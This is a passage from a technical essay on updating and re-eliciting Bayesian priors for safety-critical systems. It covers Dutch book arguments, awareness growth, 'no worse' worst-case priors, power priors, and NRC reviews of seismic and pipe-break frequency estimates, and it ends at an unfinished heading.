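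Suppose an engineer thinks that a test has an even chance of being clean, meaning that it ends without a failure, and that the chance of a hidden fault after a clean test would be 20%, but plans to call it 40% once a clean test has happened. A bettor who knows this pays the engineer 20p for a bet that returns £1 if there is a fault. If the test isn't clean, the bet is cancelled and the bettor gets the 20p back. If the test is clean, the engineer will pay 40p to buy the same bet back, and so loses 20p. To make a loss certain, the bettor also sells the engineer, for 5p, a bet that pays 10p if the test is clean. In total, the engineer loses 15p if the test is clean and 5p if it isn't.

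The bettor can do this only because the engineer has announced a plan. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that no such trap exists for someone who chooses new probabilities only after learning the evidence. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, adds that the theorems need assumptions about what the person might learn, including that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the main arguments for conditionalisation, including those based on accuracy instead of money, support only the conclusion that anyone who has a plan for responding to some evidence should plan to conditionalise on it.

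That conclusion is strong enough for ordinary testing. An engineer who plans to run 1,000 demands on an unchanged relay knows what the results could be, so an unwelcome result is no excuse for dropping the prior. But an engineer who never considered a solid-state relay had no plan for how to respond to one, so eliciting a new prior doesn't break a plan.

Pettigrew argues in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that a prior binds people only while they still see the world through it. Discovering a new possibility often makes them stop seeing the world that way. New evidence does so much less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it. For Pettigrew, the sign that a prior no longer binds someone is that they would have started with different probabilities if they had known of the possibility. They can then choose new starting probabilities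 over the longer list of possibilities and update them on all the evidence so far.

A change in the system usually calls for rethinking only the priors related to it. In Pettigrew's example, someone who realises that a friend's politics might be leftist, and not just liberal, centrist or conservative, has to rethink the friend's politics but not the number of white rhinos in the wild. Likewise, a new relay is a reason to re-elicit the relay's failure probability and anything that depends on it, but the estimates for the pumps can stay.

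### Old evidence and new possibilities

Conditionalisation has trouble explaining some changes in confidence that occur without new observations. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. A common reply is that he learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the old data. The philosopher John Earman answered with the example of a physics student who hears this fact before anything else about relativity. The student rightly becomes less confident in Newton's theory, but had never assigned the logical fact a probability that could now rise to certainty.

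Engineers can be in Einstein's position. Suppose a relay's logs contain a few brief voltage dips that nobody thought important. An engineer then reads about a kind of solder that cracks slowly and causes dips like these. The logs haven't changed, but they now support an explanation the engineer hadn't considered.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for lengthening the list, which they call reverse Bayesianism. The new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones stay the same:

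P_new(A)/P_new(B) = P_old(A)/P_old(B)

Suppose engineers blame a breakdown on either the valve or the pump, at odds of 2 to 1, and then realise that the software could be responsible. They might give the software 40%. The rule keeps the valve and pump at 2 to 1, so they get 40% and 20%. But the rule doesn't determine the software's 40%, which for a rare failure is often the number that matters most.

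The ratios needn't stay the same either. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This innocent explanation for the visit makes an affair seem less likely compared with a warm friendship. Similarly, if a software error would produce the noise that made the engineers suspect the valve, the valve should lose more probability than the pump.

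Defenders of the rule could split this into two steps, first adding the possibility with the ratios unchanged and then learning something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial because nothing happens between the steps that anyone could learn from. They allow that the rule may hold in narrower settings, such as a choice between mutually exclusive scientific theories.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani's counterexample, which Pettigrew retells, is about how to describe the possibilities. A guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, a tenant. "A tenant is singing" therefore also has a probability of 50%. Then the guest realises that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their old ratio of 1 to 1, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief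 extension*, responds by separating the revision of the list of possibilities from the assignment of probabilities to it, and argues that revising the list needs its own theory. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends the rule to cases where people discover new possibilities and rule out old ones at the same time.

Schipper shows that even slight doubt about a prior can change the ratios. Suppose an analyst gives 90% probability to a prior that makes two causes equally likely and 10% to one that makes the first cause twice as likely as the second, and acts on whichever prior is more probable. When the analyst discovers a new possibility, the first prior might split into ten versions with 9% each, while the second has a single version with 10%. The analyst now acts on the second prior, so the ratio between the causes jumps from 1 to 2, though the analyst has learned nothing new about either cause.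 This happens because the analyst acts on only one prior at a time. Averaging over the priors would have given the first cause about 52% throughout, which is another reason to keep experts' estimates separate and average over them.

For a safety assessment, keeping the old ratios is a reasonable default as long as someone checks whether the new possibility changes how the old evidence should be interpreted. If it does, the experts have to reconsider the old causes as well as the new one.

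### Would a complete prior have foreseen the change?

A prior that covered every possible redesign and every way to fail would never need replacing, so a defender of updating can blame the original prior. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, recounts that the philosopher Clark Glymour anticipated the reply that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". Glymour thought this reply didn't help explain how science works, even at its best. Leonard Savage built his decision theory around a person who plans for everything in advance, but he called that principle "preposterous if carried to extremes" and expected people to apply it to small, self-contained problems.

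The objection holds for changes that people can foresee. The maker of the protection system could have said at the start that any later version would have a 5% chance of a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 demands. The release of the second version would then have been ordinary evidence, and updating on it would have given 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, the same figure as the new prior gave. For software that changes every month, it makes sense to include the chance of new faults in the model from the start.

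For changes nobody can describe in advance, the complete prior has to rely on a catch-all hypothesis. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends such hypotheses against philosophers who think no one could rationally assign them a probability. For example, someone given a wrapped book by a lover of experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a poetry collection, even without knowing what else it could be. On de Canson's view, becoming aware of short stories only divides up an existing possibility, so we can keep both conditionalisation and a fixed space of possibilities.

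This is a good answer to the claim that catch-alls are always arbitrary. A maker can likewise use past releases to estimate how likely the next one is to contain a serious fault of some unknown kind. But the catch-all still needs a failure rate, and for a new mechanism that rate has to come from people who have examined the mechanism. It makes little practical difference whether this counts as replacing the prior or filling in a blank part of it, because somebody has to elicit the same numbers either way.

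### Choosing the answer and counting data twice

The more worrying objection is about honesty, because analysts who may discard a prior can do so whenever they dislike the result. Mayo's *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?* collects statisticians' views on this. Stephen Senn holds that if any conceivable result would make people want to change their prior, the prior was wrong from the start, even if the result they get leaves them content. Dennis Lindley, by contrast, wrote that "if a prior leads to an unacceptable posterior then I modify it". David Cox saw no inconsistency in changing a prior because of the data, but warned that people could then make even very surprising effects seem plausible after the event.

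Pettigrew's account has no rule for when to abandon a prior, and it even allows a person to switch between two reasonable sets of beliefs without learning anything. That may be acceptable for private opinions, but it would also let a licence applicant drop an inconvenient prior. Changing the prior in a safety assessment requires a reason that others can check, such as a new component, a new operating environment or a newly documented way to fail. The reason must also apply whether it raises or lowers the estimate. If a redesign is grounds for disregarding an old version's failures, it would be equally good grounds for questioning a clean record.

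An analyst can easily count data twice by accident. Mayo cites the statistician Jim Berger's remark that experts have typically seen the data before anyone elicits their prior. Suppose the engineers see the second version of the protection system pass 1,000 demands without failure and, taking that into account, put the chance of the fault at 1.9%. If the analyst treats this as a prior and updates it on the same 1,000 demands, the estimate falls from 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, as though the system had passed 2,000. The analyst can avoid this by eliciting the prior before the test, or by recording which results the experts had seen and updating only on later ones.

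I. J. Good, another statistician in Mayo's collection, recommended imagining the possible results beforehand and choosing a prior that one could accept after any of them. Nobody can do this for every result, and Good accepted that people might sometimes have to change a prior. But for the second version, checking a few cases would help a lot. Before the test, the analyst can tell the engineers that their 5% implies an estimate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 clean demands, and of 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ if the next demand then fails. If either figure seems absurd to them, they can revise the 5% before they know the result.

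## How much of the old system's record carries over to the new one?

When the protection system's maker released a second version, its engineers were 95% sure that it behaved like the first, and if it did, they credited it with all 100,000 demands the first had handled without failure. Safety standards give little guidance on how much credit is right. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only from an identical system under identical conditions, so after a small change to a program, years of operation no longer count. Other guidelines accept older evidence but don't specify how much weight to give it, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024).

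### A prior over two failure probabilities

The old record is evidence about the new system only if the analyst thinks the two systems' failure probabilities are related. To describe that relation, the analyst needs a joint prior, which is a distribution over pairs of values, one for each system's failure probability.

Suppose each system is either good, with a p of 10⁻⁵, or poor, with a p of 10⁻³, and the analyst gives each a 50% chance of being good. The old system then handles 5,000 demands without a failure. If the analyst thinks the two systems are unrelated, the new one still has a 50% chance of being good. If the analyst is certain that they are alike, meaning both good or both poor, that chance rises to 99%. If the analyst gives a 90% probability to their being alike, it rises to 89%, and no record of the old system, however long, could raise it above 90%.

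A complete joint prior is hard to state for a real system. *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* (Popov, 2013) divides an old system upgraded with a new two-channel component, such as a sensor, into four parts, each of which can work or fail on a demand. There are 16 possible outcomes, so the prior has to cover 15 separate probabilities and how they depend on each other. Few people could say how much a change in their opinion of one channel should change their opinion of the wiring.

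Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask for much less. They extend the worst-case method for one system to pairs of systems that do the same job in the same environment. The assessor states a belief about the old p, and a confidence c that the new system is no worse:

P(new p ≤ old p) = c

Several industries already use this argument informally. In the United States, a medical device maker can get simplified approval by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device on the market, and French railway law requires a change to keep safety at least equivalent to what it was before. In the formula, "no worse" is a claim about the joint prior. It restricts which pairs of values are likely for the old and new systems, but it doesn't limit either value separately, so two terrible systems can satisfy it.

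### What "no worse" guarantees

In the main example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old p is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Both statements are true together with a probability of at least

0.99 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.89

In that case the new p is also at most 0.001. In the remaining 11% the new system could fail every time, so the worst expected p before any tests is

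0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

Better knowledge of the old system would hardly help. Even if the assessor knew that its p was exactly 0.001, the worst expected value would still be 0.10, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the change. Testing the new system helps far more, as this table of worst expected values shows.

| Clean demands on the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
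|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The results are the same as they would be for a single system whose assessor is 89% confident that p is at most 0.001. The old system's record affects the results only by supporting the assessor's 99% confidence about the old system's p, so a longer record helps only if it lets the assessor state a stronger belief about that p.

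The old evidence is most useful at the start. After ten clean demands, a uniform prior on the new system alone gives an expected p of 1 in 12, while the worst case here is about 1 in 200. After 1,000 clean demands, the uniform prior gives 1 in 1,002, about the same as the worst case.

Even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, no amount of testing gets the result below 0.001. The old system could be exactly at its upper bound of 0.001, and the new system could be just as bad.

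Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this confidence, c, and they chose their examples arbitrarily. They suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, since attempts to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. With that value, the worst expected p would be 0.51 before testing but only 0.0013 after 1,000 demands without a failure. A mistake about c therefore matters much less if the new system is tested thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

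People can also be wrongly confident that a new component is an improvement. It may meet its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the system worse if the specification misdescribes what the system needs, and checking the component alone won't reveal this. The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new environment that people believe is no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4. The new rocket was harder on the platform than expected, and Ariane 5 failed on its first flight in 1996.

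### When the old system may have had no faults

The floor at 0.001 disappears if the assessor is confident enough that the old system was free of faults. If the old p is zero and the new p is no higher, the new p is zero too. Suppose the assessor gives the old system a 50% chance of being fault-free and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The probability that both are true is then at least 40%, and the worst expected p falls to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 clean demands and to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ after 10,000. If the chance that the old system is fault-free is 95% instead of 50%, these figures are about a sixth as large. But if that chance is only 10%, the probability that both are true could be zero, and the floor would return.

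In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) add the old system's record to this kind of argument. They assume some prior confidence that the design has no faults, a record of operation before the change, and some confidence from analysis that the change did not make the system less dependable. With worst-case priors, they find that the old record can contribute substantially, especially while experience with the changed system is short. Its contribution is limited and depends on the strength of the analysis of the change.

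A calculation with a complete prior shows the same pattern. Suppose the old version had a 50% chance of being fault-free, any faulty version fails once in 10,000 demands, and the change removes no faults and has a 90% chance of adding none. The table gives the new version's chance of handling its next 10,000 demands without failure.

| Clean demands on the new version | No old record | 20,000 clean old demands | Unlimited clean old demands |
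|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 87% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The old system's record is very informative on the day of the change but adds almost nothing after 50,000 new demands. Even an unlimited record can't remove the 10% doubt about the change, which only better analysis or new testing can reduce.

### Why reusing the old distribution can be optimistic

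If an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, the old system's distribution is a cautious prior before any tests, because the worst expected p for the new system equals the old system's mean. Littlewood and colleagues show that this prior stops being cautious once the new system starts to pass tests. In this table, the old system's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900), and the new system is certainly no worse.

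| Clean demands on the new system | Expected p from reusing the old distribution | Worst expected p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

After 100,000 demands without a failure, reusing the old system's record unchanged gives a figure a third of what a safe bound would be. This happens because an improvement can make a poor system good enough to pass the tests without making it good.

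Suppose the old system's probability of failure per demand, p, is equally likely to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. The new design reduces 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ and leaves 10⁻⁶ unchanged. Each design then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. If p were 10⁻³, the chance of such a record would be only about 1 in 22,000, so an assessor who reuses the old distribution for the new design concludes that p is almost certainly 10⁻⁶, with an expected value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. But if p is 10⁻⁴, the chance of a clean record is 37%. The correct expected p for the new design is therefore 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 27 times higher, even though the new design is never worse than the old one.

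The worst prior for the Beta(0.9, 900) case is an extreme example of this. For 100,000 clean demands, it sets the new p equal to the old one where the old one is below about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and lowers all higher values to that figure. No real redesign would do this. If the redesign halved every value of p, reuse would be slightly pessimistic, giving 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ when the correct figure is 8.8 × 10⁻⁶. Reuse is optimistic when the change helps poor systems much more than good ones. Debugging may well do that, since testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first.

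### When a longer old record lowers confidence

The old record can also enter the calculation directly, alongside the new one. If the old system has handled m demands and the new one n, all without failure, the likelihood of both records is

(1 − old p)^m × (1 − new p)^n

Salako and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The company is 90% confident that the chance of a fatal accident is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile in each city, and assumes that it can't be below 10⁻¹⁵ in either. It wants to claim that the chance in the new city is at most 10⁻⁸, roughly the rate for human drivers. Suppose it is 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. Before the car has driven a mile in the new city, their formula gives these worst-case levels of confidence in the claim:

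| Miles without a fatality in the old city | Confidence in the claim for the new city |
|---|---|
| 460 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 100 billion | below 0.1% |

More safe driving in the old city eventually destroys confidence in the car's safety in the new one. The company has allowed a 5% chance that the car is less safe in the new city, without specifying in which cases. The worst prior puts that 5% on the case where the car is almost perfectly safe in the old city and just misses the target in the new one. A very long clean record makes near-perfect safety in the old city the most likely explanation, which also makes this bad case more likely.

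In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) accept that this looks paradoxical but show that it follows from the stated beliefs. It can even be reasonable. Suppose the 95% comes from randomly pairing products of two development methods and finding that the newer method's product was no worse in 95% of pairs. If the old product then turns out to be exceptionally good, the new one is less likely to match it.

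Often the assessor can defend a stronger claim, that the new system is no worse with 95% confidence whatever the old p is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. A typical case is a new version that consists of the old one plus an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. Unless the monitor itself causes trouble, the new version can fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. As the old record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new system then approaches

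c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n]

where g is the engineers' goal for p, b is the bound they want to claim, and n is the number of clean demands on the new system. With no new demands, this is simply c. If the car company could defend its 95% in this form, the old city's record could raise its confidence from 90% to 95% but no further. After 100 million clean miles in the new city, confidence would be 98%, compared with 96% without any old record.

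An assessor therefore has to say exactly what "no worse" means and where the evidence for it comes from. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever version of "no worse" gives the most favourable result.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the plain version to a self-driving car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of its driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse, though the percentages support only the direction of that claim, not the 90% figure. They also assume 80% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴ in each season. They report that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the worst-case confidence that the summer p is at most 10⁻³ from 84% to 90%, and that the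 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

Those percentages are too high to be the worst case. One prior that fits all the stated beliefs has four parts:

- 70% on a p of 10⁻⁴ in both seasons
- 10% on a p just above 10⁻³ in both
- 10% on a car that never fails in winter but has a p just above 10⁻³ in summer
- 10% on a car that always fails in winter but has a p of 10⁻⁴ in summer

With this prior, the confidence is 83% without the winter record and 85% with it. The winter record still raises the confidence about as much as 160 summer scenarios would, but the confidence peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines, as it did for the two cities.

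### Counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one

Statisticians who run clinical trials often want to borrow data from earlier ones. A common tool is the power prior, which *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) traces to a paper by Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power f between zero and one:

prior for the new system ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of the old data)^f

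As *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) explains, the old data have no influence if f is zero, while if f is one the power prior is the ordinary posterior from the old data. For a beta prior, each old trial simply counts as a fraction f of a new one. If the old system failed r times in m trials, Beta(a, b) becomes

Beta(a + fr, b + f(m − r))

In Wilson and Fronczyk's work, 17 bomb tests counted as 7, which corresponds to an f of 0.41. The relay maker's engineers also implicitly chose a fraction. Their Beta(1, 199) prior for the solid-state relay equals the result of starting from their original Beta(1, 99) and counting each of the old relay's 1,000 failure-free operations as a tenth of a new-relay operation.

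It would be convenient to estimate f from the data. The normalised power prior allows this by giving f a prior of its own and updating it along with p. But clean records contain almost no information about f. For the relay, the chance that the new device operates n times without failing is

(99 + 1,000f)/(99 + 1,000f + n)

The probability of 50 clean operations is 66% if f, the weight on the old data, is zero, 80% if f is 0.1 and 96% if f is one. The clean record therefore favours full weight over none by only 1.4 to 1. If the maker starts with every value of f equally likely, the record raises the average of f from 0.50 to 0.52. Even an endless clean record would favour full weight by only 11 to 1, and with that much new data the maker would not need the old data.

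The little information in a clean record also favours a larger f, which is the wrong direction for a cautious analyst. The formula always increases with f, because a larger f means a lower expected p and so a better chance of a clean record. This would happen even if the two relays had nothing in common. A failure of the new relay on operation 51 would be more informative, as the data would then favour no weight over full weight by about 5 to 1.

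Richer data don't easily settle the fraction either. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) examines two studies with equal precision and almost identical estimates, 0.16 and 0.15. They produce about as much pooling as the normalised model permits, yet f remains uncertain. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) reports that, in simulations with large datasets, the method may discount old data more than the analyst wants. It also describes a version that sets f by how well the old and new data agree. That version can't help when both records are failure-free, because they agree perfectly however different the systems are.

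For rare failures, f has to come from engineers' judgment about the change. An assessor can easily explain f to a regulator and show the result for several values. But a single fraction is a poor description of a redesign that probably changed nothing important and may have introduced a serious fault. For the second version of the protection system, the 5% chance of such a fault gave an expected p of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ before testing. A power prior that starts from the first version's original prior, Beta(1, 10,000), gives the same figure when f is about 0.07. If the new version then handles 1,000 demands and fails on the next, the expected p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the power prior and 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ under the prior that includes the fault.

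## How do safety regulators decide whether to keep, revise or replace an old expert assessment?

When an expert assessment gets old, regulators have to judge how much it still counts, as engineers do with an old system's record after a redesign. The NRC has a general procedure for deciding this about earthquake assessments at nuclear sites. For pipe breaks, it had contractors re-examine the estimates its expert panel made in 2004.

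### Earthquake hazard

In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, with significantly different results. US agencies and the power industry then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should be done. Everyone in a SSHAC study has a defined role. Teams of experts evaluate all the data, models and methods that could matter at the site, then build a model with weighted branches for the competing interpretations. The branches should cover every interpretation that specialists could defend, including ones the teams don't favour. The teams write down their reasons, and independent reviewers follow the work throughout. Studies range from level 1, the simplest, to level 4.

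In the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the review of an old study begins with a new level 1 study. Its team collects whatever has become available since the old study and calculates the hazard again. The reviewers then consider six things:

- whether the data, models or methods have changed
- whether those changes alter the main inputs, such as where earthquakes start and how strongly the ground shakes
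- whether the calculated hazard has changed, usually for shaking expected once in 10,000 to 100,000 years
- whether the technical basis has changed, meaning the arguments that justify the inputs and their uncertainties
- how the new hazard compares with the shaking the plant was designed for
- whether the resulting risk would exceed the plant's safety targets

The review can end in five ways.

| Outcome | When it applies | Work required |
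|---|---|---|
| Replace | Many parts of the old model need changing, or the changes have large effects | A new level 3 or 4 study |
| Revise | A few parts need changing and the rest are still defensible | A level 2 or 3 study of those parts |
| Refine | A regional study needs details of one particular site | A level 2 or 3 study of those details |
| Correct | The documents contain a nontechnical error | A documented correction |
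| No update | The old study still covers the defensible interpretations | None |

Replacing a study amounts to re-eliciting the whole assessment, while revising re-elicits only some of its parts.

A changed technical basis is a reason to reconsider an old assessment even if the calculated hazard has hardly changed. Suppose new data double the estimated frequency of earthquakes near a site, while a better model of the local rock lowers the expected shaking enough to cancel the increase. The calculated hazard is the same, but the old assessment relied on an earthquake frequency and a rock model that are both out of date. Later evidence may also change the new assessment differently than it would have changed the old one, just as two priors with the same mean can lead to different posteriors from the same data.

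The NRC gives no explicit rule for deciding whether a change is significant. It relies on experts to judge, starting from the level 1 study and recording their reasoning for later reviewers. A numerical threshold for the hazard would be easier to enforce, but it would miss cases like the one above. Without a rule, though, a plant owner could call an inconvenient change insignificant. One safeguard is that the NRC wants owners and regulators to agree on the risk criteria, preferably before the review starts.

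### Ten-yearly reviews

Since 1993, the US Department of Energy has required a review of the natural hazard assessments for its nuclear facilities at least every ten years. McDuffie and Hossain (2013), in *Ten Year Reviews of Natural Phenomena Hazard (NPH) Assessments*, report that nobody recorded the reason for the rule, but they consider it prudent because data and methods keep improving. The department's guidance also allows for an update when the inputs have changed a lot but the results have not. When the paper was published, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no such rule for power plants, although its task force on the Fukushima accident had recommended one for earthquakes and floods.

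Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Application of the Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology*, describe a ten-year review of two facilities at Idaho National Laboratory. The level 1 study found a significant amount of new data, models and methods, and the reviewers decided the technical basis of the old assessment was "no longer viable". The estimated hazard had risen in some cases and fallen in others. They still concluded that no update was required, because the shaking the buildings were designed for matched or slightly exceeded the new requirements, apart from two small shortfalls they judged acceptable. The old assessment therefore remains the baseline for the next review.

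The "no update" decision was reasonable for the buildings, but it was an odd verdict on the Idaho study. Under the NRC's guidelines, which assume a power reactor with more at stake, "no update" means that the old study still represents what specialists can defend, and the Idaho study no longer did. Someone might later use the old assessment for another purpose, such as designing a new building. The level 1 study can't replace it there, because Kammerer and colleagues warn against using that study for design or safety assessments. It would have been clearer to say that the buildings can stay as they are but nobody should rely on the old assessment for anything new.

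### Why the NRC reopened the pipe-break estimates

The 2004 panel's estimates replaced earlier ones. According to NRC staff, the previous figures for small breaks came from updating those in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study to account for the absence of further such breaks. Travers (2004), in *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Break Frequencies for the Option III Risk-Informed Reevaluation*, explains that past assessments either drew on too little experience from nuclear plants or did not account for ageing. Updating an estimate with more years without a break could not have corrected for its omission of ageing, so the NRC turned to experts.

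The NRC's commissioners had asked for new estimates every ten years and a review of new types of failure every five years. The five-year review was meant to confirm that no change in operating conditions or new kind of degradation had undermined the estimates.

A new use for the panel's numbers prompted the reexamination, which appeared in February 2025, some twenty years after the panel's work. The NRC had proposed relaxing some requirements for breaks above a certain size, which its staff based partly on the size of break that the panel expected once in 100,000 years. It abandoned the proposal in 2016 but revived the idea in 2024, partly to let reactors use more highly enriched fuel and burn it for longer. *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the panel's frequencies could still support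 the revived proposal, using computer simulations of cracking welds and an update based on operating experience.

### The fracture simulations

The simulations used xLPR (Extremely Low Probability of Rupture), a program that tracks cracks in a weld until they leak or the pipe ruptures. Sallaberry and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated histories for each of four welds that the 2004 panel had used as reference cases.

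One weld joins the reactor vessel of a pressurised-water reactor to the hot leg, a 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of the vessel. None of its simulated histories ended in a break that leak detectors would have missed. To save time, the program simulated only histories in which a crack formed. Since the chance of a crack was about 1.7% in 80 years, the 5,000 histories represented about 286,000 welds. The rule of three then gives an upper bound:

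3/286,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁵

Spread over 25 years of operation, this is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. It is at the top of the range that members of the 2004 panel had calculated for the same weld, but that range ran from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷, so almost any plausible answer would have fallen in or near it. The bound also depends mainly on how many histories the computer ran. Ten times as many histories without a break would have lowered it tenfold.

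The other three welds did produce some breaks. In the 10-inch surge line of a pressurised-water reactor, the first small break came after about 35 years and larger ones after about 75. Break frequencies were similar to those calculated in 2004 for 25 years of operation and mostly lower for 60. In a 12-inch pipe of a boiling-water reactor, a few welds ruptured at the first step because the program had by chance combined a large initial crack with weak metal. Sallaberry and colleagues think such ruptures are probably unphysical. Overall, the simulations gave no reason to raise the 2004 estimates, but the tenfold reduction for large breaks did not come from them.

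The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, has also used xLPR and obtained break frequencies of the same order of magnitude as the panel's. In the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026), staff accepted xLPR's model of how cracks start, partly because its developers had made cautious assumptions when fitting it to plant data. The institute's results add support, but they aren't independent of the 2025 simulations, because an error in xLPR would affect both.

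### What was new in the tenfold reduction

The reduction came from operating experience. Sallaberry and colleagues used the precursor method, multiplying the precursor rate by the chance that a precursor becomes a break. For each kind of weld, they based a prior for the precursor rate on experience from 1970 to 2004 and updated it with US experience from 2005 to mid-2024. They couldn't do the same for the chance that a precursor becomes a break, because no large pipe had broken. Instead they worked backwards from the panel's 2004 answers:

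chance of a break per precursor = 2004 break frequency/2004 precursor rate

They used whole distributions, but the main effect is easy to see if we multiply this chance by the new precursor rate:

new break frequency = 2004 break frequency × (new precursor rate/2004 precursor rate)

The new estimate is therefore the experts' old estimate scaled by the change in the precursor rate. For the largest break in the hot leg, the mean fell from 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. For a whole plant, Sallaberry and colleagues report that the frequencies of the three largest break categories (7 inches or more) fell by at least a factor of ten. They credit more resistant alloys, changes in water chemistry, treatments that reduce stress in welds, and more inspections.

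The size of the reduction depends heavily on what counts as a precursor. In pipes wider than 6 inches, US boiling-water reactors had 648 cracks and leaks up to 2004 and 28 afterwards. Allowing for the shorter later period, the rate fell by about 94%. Most of the drop came from ordinary pipe welds in the recirculation system. At the nozzles where that system's widest pipes meet the reactor vessel, the count went from 16 to 8, so the yearly rate fell by only about a quarter. In pressurised-water reactors, the total rose from 2 to 8.

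For the hot-leg weld, Sallaberry and colleagues counted only cracks that went all the way through the metal. There was one before 2005 and there have been none since. They also list six shallower cracks that inspectors found in such welds at US plants between 2005 and 2009, none deeper than a quarter of the wall's thickness. Leaving these out is defensible, because a shallow crack that inspectors catch is far less likely to become a break. But the new estimate for this weld therefore relies on one leak in 2000 and the absence of any others.

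With so little data, the prior matters a great deal. The one leak in 7,163 weld-years gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per weld-year. Sallaberry and colleagues describe their prior as a constrained noninformative one, which for this mean is equivalent to half a leak in 3,571 weld-years. Adding the 3,371 leak-free weld-years since 2004 gives

0.5/(3,571 + 3,371) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁵

which is about half the earlier rate. They report 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth of it. Either they used a prior that gives way to new data much more easily, or the calculation contains a mistake. With the higher figure, the hot-leg estimates would have fallen by a factor of less than two.

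Sallaberry and colleagues made larger changes to the old record for some other parts. Most plants now have new steam generators with tubes made of a more resistant alloy, so one version of the estimate for burst tubes leaves out failures caused by the old alloy's corrosion. For the nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, they assumed there had been no failures since 2004, because replacements and inspections might have been fully effective. But nine reactors had recorded such failures in that time. Assuming that these measures worked is a poor way to estimate how much they helped, although a single failed nozzle can't cause a break in the three largest categories.

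### Was it enough to update half of the calculation?

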